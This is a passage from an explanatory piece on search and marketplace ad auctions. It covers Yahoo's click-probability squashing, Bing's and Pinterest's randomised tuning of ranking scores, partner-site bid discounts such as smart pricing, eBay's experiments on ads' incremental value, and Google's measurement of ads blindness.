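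In The Register's *Yahoo! 'handicaps' its search ad auctions* (2010), Preston McAfee, then Yahoo's chief economist, said that the company had been deliberately squashing click probabilities since 2007. An ad with a very high click probability is hard to beat, he explained, so Yahoo reduced its advantage. Advertisers who had been sure to lose then had a chance of winning and bid more, and the leader bid more to stay ahead. McAfee said that the most profitable exponent was between 0 and 1.

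The idea came from a 2007 paper by two Yahoo researchers, Sébastien Lahaie and David Pennock. They simulated auctions using bids and click rates modelled on one popular Yahoo keyword, and revenue was highest at α = 0, which gives clicks no weight. Linden, Meek and Chickering (2011) report in *The Pollution Effect* that on this keyword, advertisers who valued clicks more also tended to have ads that people clicked more (a correlation of 0.4). The leading ads were presumably more like F than like B, which would explain why handicapping them raised revenue so much.

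A Yahoo blog post quoted by The Register said that squashing could raise revenue significantly "at the expense of advertiser and user satisfaction". It recommended deciding first how much relevance the company was willing to lose and then maximising revenue within that limit. Such a limit gives users some protection, but the simulation could not help to set it, because its users never tired of bad ads. Google did not answer The Register's question about whether it also used squashing. Evidence about changes to Google's scores came out only later, at its antitrust trial.

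### Adding lost attention to the simulation

Linden, Meek and Chickering, whose work at Microsoft was first presented in 2009, thought that Lahaie and Pennock had left out the main drawback of a low exponent. Lahaie and Pennock's simulation took click rates from auctions that Yahoo had run at one exponent and used them for every other exponent. But a low exponent puts unwanted ads at the top of the page, which should cause ads blindness and reduce clicks for every advertiser. Linden and colleagues call this the pollution effect.

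They first repeated the original study. They simulated 9.6 million auctions, with 13 advertisers competing for 12 positions on each page, and varied the exponent from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1. They drew each advertiser's value per click and click rate at random from the distributions that Lahaie and Pennock had fitted to the Yahoo keyword. They assumed that bids had settled into an equilibrium in which no advertiser would prefer another's position at that position's price.

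Revenue again peaked at α = 0. The total value of the clicks, which the advertisers and the search engine share, hardly changed between α = 0 and α = 2. Relevance, measured by the number of clicks on ads, rose with α. So with a low exponent, the search engine earned more, mainly by taking a bigger share of the clicks' value from advertisers, while users got ads they found less useful.

In the second round, click rates for all ads rose and fell with α. Revenue was now nearly flat for α from 0.3 to 2.0, with a slight maximum at 1.5 and above. Relevance and total value increased almost linearly with α. Linden and colleagues argue that if the search engine earns about the same at 0.3 and at 2.0, it may as well choose a high α, which benefits users and advertisers.

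That would benefit everyone, but it depends on an assumed fall in attention that nobody had measured. Linden and colleagues call the fall modest between α = 0 and α = 1.5. If the shift is even, as their parameters suggest, the average ad's click rate rises from about 7.7% to 11.0% over that range, an increase of more than 40%. That seems large for a ranking change that still shows 12 of the 13 ads.

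Much of the second result also follows from the assumption. In this model, if every ad gets 10% fewer clicks at a given exponent, revenue, relevance and total value all fall by 10%. The new curves are therefore roughly the old ones multiplied by the attention Linden and colleagues assumed at each exponent. Squashing is worthwhile if the gain from the handicap exceeds the loss from reduced attention. The simulation estimates that gain but takes the loss as given.

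They tested how much the size of the shift in click rates matters. When they made the shift 20% smaller, the most profitable values of the exponent α were between 0.2 and 0.5, with a peak at 0.4, although values up to 1.1 cost the search engine only a little. When they made it 20% larger, revenue kept rising beyond α = 1, and the best range was 1 to 2. An error of one fifth in this unmeasured quantity is therefore enough to change the advice from favouring high bids to favouring popular ads.

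Linden and colleagues took some reassurance from their belief that all the major search engines had settled on α = 1, far from the 0 that the original simulation recommended. But by McAfee's account, Yahoo had already been squashing for two years when they presented the paper. They wanted better data on the effect and a test on a live search engine, and both were needed.

A single exponent for the whole page may not be the best design. *Multi-Score Position Auctions* reports simulations in which squashing only the first position produced more revenue and more clicks than squashing every position. These simulations used the same Yahoo distribution of values and click rates as the earlier studies, so they also depend on that one dataset.

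### When the click estimates are unreliable

*Efficient Ranking in Sponsored Search* (Lahaie and McAfee, 2011) gives a different reason for an exponent below 1. Click probabilities are estimates, though the usual analysis treats them as exact, and the highest ones are often high partly by chance.

Suppose that two new ads have each had 50 views. The first got 5 clicks and bids $2, and the second got 3 clicks and bids $3. Their observed click rates are 10% and 6%, so if ads are ranked by bid times click rate, the first wins by 0.20 to 0.18. But if ads for this search usually get clicks from about 4% of viewers, both ads have probably been lucky, and the first has probably been luckier. A statistician would therefore move both estimates towards 4%. If that 4% average gets the same weight as the 50 views, the estimates become 7% and 5%, and the second ad wins by 0.15 to 0.14.

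An exponent below 1 has a similar effect, because it shrinks the gap between high and low estimates. With α = 0.5, the second ad also wins. Lahaie and McAfee prove that for many common statistical distributions, an exponent slightly below 1 gives a higher expected total value than 1 does. If click rates follow a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithms form a bell curve), which fitted Yahoo's data well, there is an exponent that gives exactly the right ranking:

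α = m ÷ (m + N/S)

Here m is the number of observations of each ad, N is the variance of the noise in one observation, and S is the variance of the true differences between ads, both measured on the logarithms. With no data, α is 0 and the engine can rank ads only by their bids. As data accumulate, α approaches 1.

Lahaie and McAfee estimated the exponent for 200 keywords from Yahoo's logs for June 2010. It averaged 0.64 for keywords with fewer than 180 ad clicks a month and 0.78 for those with more. These figures are probably too low for a real search engine. Lahaie and McAfee used raw click rates, whereas Yahoo ranked ads by the output of a learned model, which should already have removed some of the random variation. They also assumed that every ad on a keyword had the same amount of data, though new ads arrive all the time.

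An exponent of 0.7 could therefore be meant to correct for noise or to make popular advertisers pay more. McAfee gave the second explanation to The Register in 2010 and the first in the paper a year later. Both can be true, and an outsider could not tell from the exponent alone which applied. A publisher correcting for noise should move α towards 1 as its predictions improve, but one seeking revenue would still have an incentive to squash.

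Uncertainty about new ads gives publishers another way to raise prices. *Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025) studies a platform that starts each new ad with a guess about its conversion rate and revises the guess as results come in. If the platform chooses its starting guesses to raise auction revenue as well as to learn quickly which ads are good, the best guesses are substantially higher and revenue is significantly greater. A higher guess can raise revenue even when the new ad loses. If A were new and its estimated click probability were 5.5% instead of 5%, B would still win but would pay $5.50 a click instead of $5. In this study too, the policies that brought in more revenue tended to pick less valuable ads.

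### Tuning the exponent on real clicks

Bing's engineers wanted to choose the exponent α and the reserves without relying on simulated users. The usual method would have been to rerun old auctions with new settings and use a click model to predict which ads people would have clicked. But Bottou and colleagues point out that if α is there to compensate for errors in the click model, the same model isn't a reliable way to evaluate it.

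Instead, they changed the settings slightly at random on live pages and recorded what people did. They could then estimate the results of a different policy by giving some of the recorded pages more weight than others.

Suppose that an engine multiplies its reserves by 0.8 on a quarter of pages, by 1 on half and by 1.2 on the remaining quarter, always choosing at random. Users click an average of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.24 ads per page. The team wants to know what would have happened if the engine had used 1 and 1.2 equally often and never 0.8. It counts each page with a multiplier of 1.2 twice, counts each page with a multiplier of 1 once and ignores the others. The answer is 0.26 clicks per page. In general:

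weight of a page = probability of its setting under the new policy ÷ probability under the policy in use

Because the settings were random, no hidden factor explains why some pages got a high reserve and others a low one. The clicks are also real, so the team needs no theory of why people click. The method becomes unreliable for policies far from anything the engine tried, because a handful of pages then get enormous weights. The Bing team discarded the pages with the most extreme weights, calculated the worst result consistent with the rest, and looked for the settings that made this worst result as good as possible.

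A first trial covered 22 million result pages over five weeks and applied random multipliers, almost all between about 0.5 and 1.7, to the reserves for the mainline positions. To check the estimates, the team ran the engine on other traffic with reserves about 18% lower. The number of mainline ads, clicks and revenue all closely matched the predictions from the weighted data. The randomisation itself slightly increased the number of mainline ads and had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

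The team then randomised both the exponent α and the reserves and collected 12 million pages over four weeks. The two have to be adjusted together because α changes the scale of the scores. In the three-ad example, scores range from 0.08 to 0.12 at α = 1 and from 0.28 to 0.85 at α = 0.5, so a reserve of 0.11 would block two of the ads at α = 1 and none at α = 0.5. The team also allowed different settings for different groups of queries, since a search for "car insurance" attracts far more advertising than one about the philosophy of causation. It aimed to maximise the value of clicks to advertisers (before subtracting what they paid) under a cap on mainline ads.

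The choice of value over revenue matters most for cases like F and G. If bids equal what clicks are worth, F's clicks are worth 20 cents a view to its advertiser at both α = 1 and α = 0.5. Tuning for revenue would select 0.5, which brings in 6 cents more. Tuning for value would rank the two settings equally, and both above α = 0, where G wins and the value falls to 10 cents. Bottou and colleagues hoped that tuning for value would also help Bing's later revenue, since advertisers who do well keep bidding. The calculation accounts for users only through the cap and their clicks.

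### How advertisers respond, and why users are harder

The tuning exercise assumed that neither advertisers nor users would react to the new settings. Bottou and colleagues also worked out a way to allow for advertisers' reactions, using an idea from physics: changing a system so slowly that it is always in balance.

The first step is to infer what a click is worth to each advertiser. Suppose that an advertiser gets 1,000 clicks for $1,500, and a slightly higher bid would bring 20 more clicks and add $50 to the bill. Each extra click would cost $2.50. If a click were worth much more than that, the advertiser would have raised its bid, and if it were worth much less, it would have lowered it. So:

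value of a click ≈ extra cost of a slightly higher bid ÷ extra clicks it brings

The publisher can learn these two quantities by varying its own click estimates. It can't vary the bids, because advertisers expect to pay prices based on the bids they entered. But multiplying an ad's click estimate by 1.1 changes the ranking exactly as multiplying its bid by 1.1 would, so the publisher can see how clicks would respond to a different bid while still calculating the price from the real one.

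The second step is to ask how each advertiser would adjust after a small change in the auction. Every advertiser's best bid depends on the others' bids, so the publisher has to solve for all the adjustments at once. It can then calculate:

total effect of a change = direct effect + sum over advertisers of (change in bid × effect of that bid)

For example, if the publisher lowers α a little, the direct effect might be that F's owner pays more. The total effect also includes what happens after F's owner cuts its bid and G's owner raises its own.

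Bottou and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only for small changes. It can't cover advertisers whose ads hardly ever appear, or those who would have joined the auction under different rules. For extreme bidders who try to capture every opportunity to show an ad, it gives only a minimum value. The equations also can't predict what advertisers will do if no bid gives them an acceptable return. Still, the method is much better than assuming that advertisers don't respond at all.

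In principle, the same equations could include users, with their willingness to visit the site and click on ads taking the place of a bid. Bottou and colleagues propose this but had not done it. They first needed experiments on how users respond to better or worse ads, because their existing data did not show this. In the reserve trial, Bing assigned each page view at random regardless of who was looking, so one person might see strict reserves in the morning and loose ones in the afternoon. This measures the immediate effect on clicks well, but no one spends long enough under one setting to form a habit. To measure ads blindness, a publisher has to keep the same people in the same group for weeks or months.

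### Scores set by a model for each user

The exponent is a single number, or one for each group of queries. Some publishers now use several numbers and let a learned system choose them afresh each time someone opens a page. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender*, describe how Pinterest does this. Its score adds user benefits to the expected payment instead of changing the weight of the click probability:

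rank-score = bid × probability of the action the advertiser pays for + sum of (weight × probability of each other useful action)

The useful actions include a click, a click that leads to more than 30 seconds on the advertiser's page, and a purchase or other conversion. An ad whose expected payment is below the reserve gets a score of zero. Managers from several departments usually set these weights, which are the same for everyone.

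On at most 0.5% of ad requests, Pinterest's engine chose at random among 1,000 combinations of weights and reserve price. Bing used the same kind of limited randomisation. A neural network then learned which of Pinterest's combinations earned the highest reward for each type of user and time of day.

The company still has to define the reward, and a live test with three definitions shows how much depends on it. These are the changes for the users and requests that the system handled, compared with weights set by hand:

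| Reward | Revenue | Click rate | Rate of clicks over 30 seconds | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue only | +0.23% | −0.74% | −3.81% | −6.29% |
| Revenue and user value, same weights for all campaign types | −1.29% | +11.0% | +11.4% | −1.05% |
| Revenue and user value, formula adapted to the type of campaign | −0.16% | +9.71% | +7.73% | +1.26% |

The 0.16% drop in revenue in the last row was not statistically significant. Across the whole platform, this version raised revenue by 0.27% and the click rate by 1.62%.

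In this test, pursuing revenue alone raised it by about a quarter of a percent and lowered the conversion rate by more than 6%. Giving users' actions some weight left revenue about the same and brought far more clicks. The middle version lost revenue because it used the same weights for every type of campaign. Near the most profitable settings, Pinterest could apparently serve users and advertisers much better while giving up very little revenue. Linden and colleagues found a similarly flat revenue curve, but this test measured clicks by real people.

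But Yang and colleagues deliberately designed the system to consider only the current request, and they leave long-term rewards to future work. For people who have clicked a lot of ads in the past, the system learned to put more weight on clicks and to lower the reserve, which lets more ads qualify. That makes sense for the current request. A system that also considered later requests might be more careful with these people, because they are the most willing to click and that willingness has the furthest to fall.

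On large platforms, a score can also rank only the ads that an earlier stage has shortlisted. Alibaba has made that stage take bids into account. *Bidding-Aware Retrieval for Multi-Stage Consistency in Online Advertising* (2025) reports a month-long live test in which revenue rose by 4.32%, the click rate by 0.31%, and advertisers' sales per dollar spent by only 0.01%. Since advertisers spent over 4% more and got almost the same return per dollar, their sales must also have risen by about 4%, so the extra revenue did not come from higher prices alone. The test provides less evidence about users, because Alibaba measured their experience only by the click rate.

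### Learning how many ads to show

Other systems learn the ad load instead of the ranking. Logged data are especially misleading here, because if a feed already shows more ads to its keenest users, ads and long visits will seem to go together. *Session-Level Dynamic Ad Load Optimization using Offline Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Meta to correct for this. It learns from past records how to adjust the number and type of ads during a visit, accounting for how each choice affects the rest of the visit. On logged data, it did over 80% better than the best system Meta had in use. In live tests after launch, it improved the trade-off between engagement and advertising by a double-digit percentage. That could mean more engagement for the same advertising or more advertising for the same engagement, which would affect users differently.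 The system plans over only one visit, so it can learn when an ad will make someone close the app, but it can't learn whether a month of ads will make them stop using it.

Rashid and Yoganarasimhan followed their experiment on the Android app store with a system that chooses between one and six ads for each search. For every query and every number of ads, it keeps recent averages of revenue and app installs, combines them into one score and picks the number of ads that scores highest. It has no model of users or advertisers. If a company stops advertising on searches for its own name, the averages change and the system shows fewer ads there.

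The experiment ran for 22 days on 22.3 million users. The system showed an average of 3.1 ads per search, often either very few or nearly the maximum. Revenue was about the same as with five ads on every search, and users installed about 3% more apps. Most of the improvement came from leaving extra ads off searches where they earned little. The best single number of ads for all searches was three in the original 66 days but five during the later 22, so a fixed rule can quickly go out of date.

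The score still depends on how much revenue the store assigns to an install. It also counts only what happens during the search itself, so it leaves out the slow fall in daily engagement that Rashid and Yoganarasimhan had found among people who saw at least four ads. They used installs to represent user satisfaction partly because the store can see them immediately and connect them to a particular search.

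Unlike Bing's reserve trial, their design would let the store detect such a fall. The learned system serves 90% of users, and the other 10% are split into six groups, each of which always sees a fixed number of ads, from one to six. These groups supply the random variation the system learns from. Because each person stays in the same group, the store can also compare how often people come back after months of seeing one ad or six, if it keeps the groups running that long.

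## Bid discounts and what advertisers gain

A publisher can lose advertisers as well as users. Advertisers find out that they are overpaying when they compare their spending with their sales, and the bid discount is meant to correct this. Bottou and colleagues discuss the discount in one sentence, writing that publishers adapt bids to situations in which advertisers lack the full information that auction theory assumes. They give no formula and don't say how large the discounts were.

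A user-cost charge makes an advertiser pay for the harm it does to other people, whereas a bid discount protects the advertiser from its own lack of information. Any benefit to users from the discount is incidental. For example, an ad that users enjoy but never buy from would get a large discount and appear lower on the page.

### One bid for clicks of different worth

The best-documented discounts apply to partner sites, which are other companies' sites where Google or Yahoo places ads. The site's owner gets a share of what the advertiser pays.

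Suppose a sale is worth $100 to an advertiser before the cost of ads. Its ad leads to a purchase by 6% of the people who click it on the search engine's own pages and 2% of those who click it on a partner site.

value of a click = value of a sale × chance that the click leads to a sale

A search click is therefore worth $6 and a partner click $2. If the advertiser has to enter one bid for both, no figure is right. At $6, with rivals close behind, a thousand partner clicks cost about $6,000 and bring 20 sales worth $2,000, so the advertiser pays three times what the clicks are worth. At $2, it loses most of the search clicks to rivals. The simplest discount would multiply the bid by the ratio of the two conversion rates:

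discounted bid = bid × (conversion rate on the partner site ÷ conversion rate on search)

This turns the $6 bid into $2 on the partner site and leaves it alone on search.

The second-price rule gives some protection without a discount, since the advertiser pays only $1.50 if that is enough to keep its position. But its rivals probably also enter one bid for both places, so their bids on the partner site are too high as well.

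Clicks on a search engine's own pages can also differ in value. A company that bids on a competitor's name attracts people who were looking for the competitor. Hui and Liu (2022), in *Quality Certificates Alleviate Consumer Aversion to Sponsored Search Advertising*, cite a study of Bing that found such traffic to be of low quality.

### Smart pricing and quality-based pricing

Google called its discount smart pricing and used it in AdSense, the programme through which it places ads on other people's sites. *Smart Pricing may increase average publisher revenue* (Calvert, 2012) explains that one bid could enter auctions for thousands or even millions of ad slots, and that Google discounted it on each site according to what clicks there were worth to advertisers. In *The facts about smart pricing* (2005), Google told site owners that the price of an ad also depended on the bid, the quality of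 the ad and the competition, and that a site's click rate has no effect on advertisers' return on investment.

Yahoo introduced quality-based pricing in June 2007. Until then, according to the announcement quoted in *And…Yahoo Rolls Out New "Quality Pricing Model"* (Battelle, 2007), it had charged advertisers the same for traffic from every site in its network. Search Engine Roundtable's *Concerns Over Yahoo!'s New Quality Based Pricing* (2007) reported that the discount on a site's traffic depended partly on how often its clicks led to a sale or another goal, such as a completed form, compared with other sites in the same keyword market.

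A discount that cuts every bid on a site by the same fraction changes the prices but not the order of the ads. If two advertisers bid $6 and $4.50 and the publisher cuts both bids by two thirds, the first still wins and pays $1.50 instead of $4.50. Google's discount, called smart pricing, apparently did more than change prices, because *Insight into your earnings (Part II)* (Lee, 2010), a post on Google's AdSense blog, says that it could affect which ad won. Lee also says that Google and the site's owner always split the payment in the same proportions, so each discount reduced Google's income too.

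Search advertisers get another kind of discount without any special rule, because a generalized second-price auction charges less per click for ads that people click more often. When ad A has to beat C's score of 0.08, it pays $1.60 a click if one viewer in twenty clicks and 80 cents if one in ten does. The publisher earns 8 cents a view either way. This discount doesn't depend on sales, so the deceptive ad E got it too. Publishers add quality terms to the rank-score partly to prevent that.

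### When the publisher's estimate is wrong

This depends on the publisher knowing that 2% of the partner site's clicks lead to sales. If it estimates 1%, it cuts the bid to $1, and the advertiser misses clicks that are worth $2. If it estimates 4%, the bid becomes $4, and the advertiser may pay twice what the clicks are worth.

Errors of this size are easy to make because sales are rare. If the true rate is 2%, a hundred clicks have a 13% chance of bringing no sales and a 14% chance of bringing four or more, which would make the site look at least twice as good as it is. A publisher can reduce the noise by pooling results from all the advertisers on a site, but the average may be wrong for any one of them. A tackle shop on a fishing forum full of insurance ads would get a discount based mostly on how badly the insurance sells, and could lose clicks it would have been willing to pay for.

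The publisher also has a reason to worry more about underestimates than overestimates. An underestimate loses it money immediately, while an overestimate brings in extra money until advertisers notice, which may take a while. Suppose an advertiser gets 1,000 search clicks at $3 and 500 partner clicks at $4. It spends $5,000 and makes 70 sales worth $7,000, so the campaign as a whole looks profitable. But the partner clicks cost $2,000 and brought only ten sales, worth $1,000.

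The advertiser needs separate figures for the partner site to find that loss, and would also need to know how Google calculated the discount to check it. Lee wrote that Google could not explain its algorithms in detail. By 2018, according to Search Engine Land's *Google adds Smart Bidding for search partners*, advertisers could separate the results of Google's search partners from those of Google itself. That would reveal the loss in the example, but good results from other partner sites can hide a bad site's results in the combined figure.

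In Search Engine Roundtable's *Yahoo Addresses Concerns Over New Search Ad Pricing Model*, a Yahoo vice president also tried to reassure advertisers by promising that they would never pay more than their maximum bid. That promise doesn't help an advertiser that bids $6 and pays $4 for a click worth $2. According to VanBoskirk's *Yahoo! Takes Baby Steps Toward Much Needed Search Improvement*, Yahoo later announced something more useful, which was separate reports for partner sites, followed by separate bids. With both, an advertiser can bid $2 on partner sites and $6 elsewhere without having to trust a discount set by someone else.

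### Automated bidding takes over

Few advertisers want to set a separate bid for every site, and most now let software do it. Google's help page *Manual bidding in Search Partner Network* describes smart pricing as the system that historically adjusted manual bids on partner sites. Since October 2018, Google has been able to use Smart Bidding, its software for setting a bid in each auction, instead of smart pricing for advertisers who track sales and have enough data. Google does not say there whether the old discount still applies to other advertisers. Yahoo's scheme presumably ended when the company moved its search advertising to Microsoft's system in 2010. The lower price for often-clicked ads is still part of the second-price rule.

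Smart Bidding can raise a bid as well as lower it. It takes the advertiser's average cost per sale on Google Search and aims for a similar cost on partner sites. In Google's example that cost is $50, so a click with a 6% conversion rate is worth a bid of $3. The software would bid $1 on a partner site with a 2% conversion rate and $4 on one with an 8% rate.

The software can also distinguish one person or search from another on the same site. Search Engine Land reports that Smart Bidding uses the same information as smart pricing plus facts about potential customers, such as whether they belong to a group that has rarely bought anything. Google's *About Smart Bidding* gives the example of a shoe shop, for which a search for "leather boots" is more promising than one for "boot repairs".

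This solves the problem of a single bid, but the target is an average, so the software can meet it while buying some sales for more than they are worth. Suppose an advertiser makes ten sales on partner sites, each worth $100, at a total cost of $300. Its profit is $700. If the target is $50 per sale, the software can spend more, and it buys three further sales for $350. The average cost is now exactly $50, but the extra sales cost about $117 each. The advertiser's profit has fallen to $650, while its payments have more than doubled. It would notice the loss only if it compared its profits at two different targets.

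An advertiser could avoid the risk of clicks that don't lead to sales by paying only for sales. In *Bidding Basics*, Google lists payment per conversion as an option for eligible advertisers, but only for display ads. A publisher might not want to offer this everywhere, possibly because it would earn less. In a theoretical model by Ilango, the company that runs the auction does best by charging per click, while charging per sale leaves consumers better off at that company's expense.

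### Why no one has tested a discount directly

No public experiment appears to have given a discount to some advertisers but not others and compared the results. Such an experiment would be hard to interpret because the two groups would compete in the same auctions. If half the advertisers bid less on a poor site, clicks there would also become cheaper for the other half, so the comparison would miss part of the benefit.

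*A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) names two common designs for testing changes to bidding. A campaign-level test puts some campaigns under the new rule and others under the old one, so the two groups still compete. A budget-split test divides each campaign's budget in two and runs each part on separate users, which keeps the auctions apart. However, the advertiser still sets one overall bid or budget based on its combined results, so a budget-split test will not detect whether the discount would eventually lead it to bid more. Bottou and colleagues thought it was probably impossible to control for users and advertisers at the same time.

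A better automated bidder can help one advertiser by taking clicks from another, without benefiting advertisers as a group. *PlatformBid* (2026), a benchmark for bidding software, therefore includes a test in which all 48 simulated advertisers use the same program, and it averages their scores. In another test, seven advertisers get double their usual budget, as they might during a sales promotion, and the benchmark reports separately how the other 41 perform against these richer rivals. These tests measure the effect on the whole market better than a test on one advertiser would. But the average can rise while some advertisers do worse, and the advertisers are simulated.

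### Sales that would have happened anyway

There is much better evidence on whether the click caused the sale, a question that comes before any discount. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis tested this in field experiments at eBay, which was then spending heavily on search ads. The experiments, published in 2015, involved tens of millions of dollars of advertising.

When eBay stopped paying for ads on searches that included its own name, such as "eBay shoes", its traffic hardly changed, because people clicked the free link to eBay in the ordinary results. A second experiment switched off Google ads for other keywords in some parts of the United States and compared sales there with sales elsewhere. The ads did bring in new and occasional customers, but most of the money went on clicks by regular customers, who bought just as much without the ads. The estimated average return was −63%, with a confidence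 interval that was wide but entirely below zero. Comparisons of spending and sales without an experiment had suggested large profits.

A discount based on conversion rates can badly misprice clicks for the same reason. In the earlier example, 6% of search clicks led to sales. If five out of six of those buyers would have come through a free link, only 1% of clicks produced an additional sale, so a search click is worth $1. On the partner site, 2% of clicks led to sales. If none of those buyers had heard of the advertiser before, a partner click is worth $2, twice as much as a search click, but the discount sets its price at a third of a search click's. Smart Bidding would make the same mistake if it relied on the same count of sales.

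Few companies are as well known as eBay, and by this reasoning a new shop that doesn't appear in the free results has far fewer sales to lose. For a famous brand, though, ordinary conversion data can't provide the most important estimate.

### Sponsored listings in online marketplaces

eBay also sells ads on its own site, where sellers pay to have their products listed more prominently in the search results. Hui and Liu describe how this worked in 2020. Each seller offered a percentage of the sale price, and eBay ranked listings by a score based on that offer and the quality of the listing. The seller paid only if the advertised item sold. No seller could overpay for clicks that led nowhere, so eBay had in effect solved the problem that discounts are meant to solve.

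Moshary's *Does Sponsored Search Advertising Augment Organic Search?* tests whether ads on such a marketplace increase total sales. The paper does not name the platform, but Hui and Liu identify it as eBay in their account of an earlier version. The experiment removed all sponsored listings for 3% of visitors. People who saw the ads made fewer purchases overall than those visitors, and some of the advertised products' sales replaced sales of ordinary listings. The platform still profited from the ads because sellers paid more for them than it lost in commissions.

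Some invented figures show how both can happen. Without ads, visitors buy 100 items at $50 each, and the platform takes a 10% commission, or $500. With ads, they buy 98 items. The commission falls to $490, but sellers pay another 5% on the half of the items sold through ads, which adds $122.50. The platform therefore collects $112.50 more from sellers, who also take in $100 less from buyers. Each seller may still be right to advertise, since otherwise a competitor will take the sale.

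Rashid and Yoganarasimhan found a similar pattern in their app store experiment, where extra ads raised revenue but reduced total installs. Ads accounted for only 377,425 of the 15.9 million installs. Because unpaid results produced the other 98%, even a small percentage loss there can outweigh a large percentage gain for advertisers.

Other marketplaces have had different results. Columbia Business School describes an eight-day experiment on the Indian marketplace Flipkart, which split about 1.2 million app users into three groups and varied the ad positions each group saw. Raising the share of sponsored listings by about ten percentage points had no overall effect on clicks or purchases. Hui and Liu also cite a food delivery app in Asia on which labelling a restaurant as an advertiser made people more likely to call it, perhaps because they took the ad as a sign of quality. Hui and Liu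 conclude that the response to ads has to be measured in each market.

A seller whose product already ranks among the first few results may even pay for an ad and sell less. *Do Sellers Benefit from Sponsored Product Listings?* found that shoppers preferred an ordinary listing to a sponsored one for the same product when the listing was near the top of the page, and were indifferent when it was further down. The study covered 448,417 listings of 8,720 products (UCR School of Business, 2023).

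Hui and Liu analyzed an experiment in which eBay marked ads as either "Sponsored" or "SPONSORED" for two weeks. The capital letters shifted clicks and purchases from ads to ordinary listings. Sales fell by 18.7% for ads without a quality badge and by 6.8% for ads with one. When a fault removed the badges from the whole site for about three weeks, the rate at which listings sold fell by 14.2% more for ads than for ordinary listings.

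Good sellers and the publisher can therefore both gain when the publisher certifies quality. But Hui and Liu point out that a publisher could also earn more by making its ad labels less noticeable. Advertisers' sales would increase too, at least for a time, because shoppers would find it harder to avoid listings they would rather not choose.

### How the gain is divided

A correction that sends each click to the advertiser who values it most increases the total value of the clicks. Whether advertisers gain depends on what they then pay.

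Suppose the earlier advertiser, which values a search click at $6 and a partner click at $2, gets equal numbers of both. On search, a rival bids $5, its full value for a click, and the next bid is $3. On the partner site, another company bids $4. If the advertiser must use one bid for both places, a bid of $6 earns it $1 on each search click but loses it $2 on each partner click, so it stays out. With a discount that cuts its partner bid to $2, it loses the partner clicks but wins the search clicks at $5 each, so taking part is worthwhile.

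| Per search click | Without the discount | With the discount |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the winner | $5 | $6 |
| Publisher's revenue | $3 | $5 |
| Winner's profit | $2 | $1 |

The discount raises total value by $1 and the publisher's revenue by $2. The advertiser is better off, but the rival that used to win loses more than the advertiser gains. These results depend on the bids, and if all the bids on a site were too high to begin with, a discount would only lower the price.

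Google argued that smart pricing would pay for itself in this way. *Smart Pricing Grows the Pie* (Calvert, 2012) uses a model to show that in many simple cases advertisers respond to discounts by bidding more and spending more in total than they would have without them. Calvert makes no claim about the effect on any real network. An advertiser that chooses to spend more presumably expects to profit, but higher spending doesn't show that the advertiser keeps much of the added value.

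In a more recent simulation, *Designing Ad Auctions with Targeting Information* (2026) uses bidding data from a large online retailer to compare the generalized second-price auction with a design that also accounts for the groups of shoppers each advertiser wants to reach. The new design increased the publisher's revenue by 91%, advertisers' welfare by 62% and the total by 79%. If the total is the sum of the other two, the publisher's share rose from about 59% to about 63%. Advertisers gained mostly because the publisher sold more of its ad space. Alibaba's month-long live test of bid-aware ad selection offers some support from real advertisers, whose spending and sales both rose by about 4%.

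Advertisers may do worse when the platform that sells the ads also runs their campaigns. Bergemann, Bonatti and Wu (2024) report in *How Do Digital Advertising Auctions Impact Product Prices?* that over 80% of Google's advertisers used automated bidding in 2023, and that it accounted for 60% of spending. They model a platform that knows what every shopper would pay for every product and shows each shopper one offer. In one version, sellers use the platform's data to bid for shoppers, while in the other they pay a fixed fee and leave everything to the platform.

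Both versions match every shopper on the platform with the right product, so no other arrangement could create more value on the platform. The platform keeps most of that value. Under the fixed fee, if a seller refuses to join, the platform promotes a competitor's product instead, at a price as low as zero if necessary. The platform can charge a high fee because refusing is so bad for the seller.

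Sellers also raise the regular prices on their own websites, because shoppers can check those prices, which limits what sellers can charge on the platform. When sellers bid for shoppers, a higher regular price also leads rivals to bid more, which makes the increase less attractive. The fixed fee removes that restraint, so regular prices rise further, even for people who never use the platform. Bergemann and colleagues assume a monopoly with perfect knowledge, which exaggerates the power of any real company. But the UK's competition authority, which they quote, raised a similar concern in 2020 that a platform with market power could use automated bidding to take more from advertisers, who would pass the cost on to their customers.

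## Experiments on how users learn to ignore ads

The simulations of squashing had to assume how much attention users withdraw when ads get worse. Hohnhold and colleagues in Google's search ads group measured it by comparing groups of people who see the same ads on the same day but saw different ads over the preceding months. If one group clicks less, the ads its members saw earlier must have made them less willing to click, an effect called ads blindness. The researchers also found the opposite effect, ads sightedness, in which people who have been seeing better ads become more willing to click.

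### Why an ordinary A/B test misses learning

An A/B test splits users at random, shows one group the current version of a page (A) and the other a new version (B), and compares how the two groups behave. Most such tests end before habits have time to change. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms and finds that a typical test on these platforms lasts between three days and three months. It also cites a survey of 13 organisations in which most tests ran for two weeks or less.

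A longer test gives users time to learn, but its result is hard to interpret. Suppose the publisher lowers its reserve price for group B, which then sees 130 ads for every 100 shown to group A. On the first day, users click 5.0% of the ads in A and 4.0% of those in B, because the added ads are weaker. Three months later, the rate is still 5.0% in A but has dropped to 3.6% in B.

The further drop might be ads blindness, but B's click rate would also fall, with no change in users' habits, if some good advertisers had run out of budget and worse ones had taken the added places. Hohnhold and colleagues found it "basically impossible" to correct for such shifts with a statistical model. Seasons, software updates and many other things can cause them. The learned effect is often much smaller than the immediate one, so even a small shift can hide it.

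### Two comparisons that isolate learning

The solution was a better experiment. Suppose that at the end of the three months the publisher could observe all four combinations of what people see today and what they have been seeing:

| | Sees A today | Sees B today |
|---|---|---|
| Saw A for three months | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Saw B for three months | 4.5% | 3.6% |

The ordinary A/B test compares 5.0% with 3.6%, but those two groups differ both in the ads they see today and in the ads they saw before. The two groups within a column see the same ads today, so they differ only in their history. In both columns, the people accustomed to B click 10% less.

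The left-hand column shows what Hohnhold and colleagues call a post-period. After the three months, the publisher shows A to both groups and looks for a difference between them. Companies normally give everyone identical treatment to check their experiment software for faults and hope to find no difference, but here a difference is the result they are looking for. Google also runs this comparison before the experiment to confirm that the groups start out alike.

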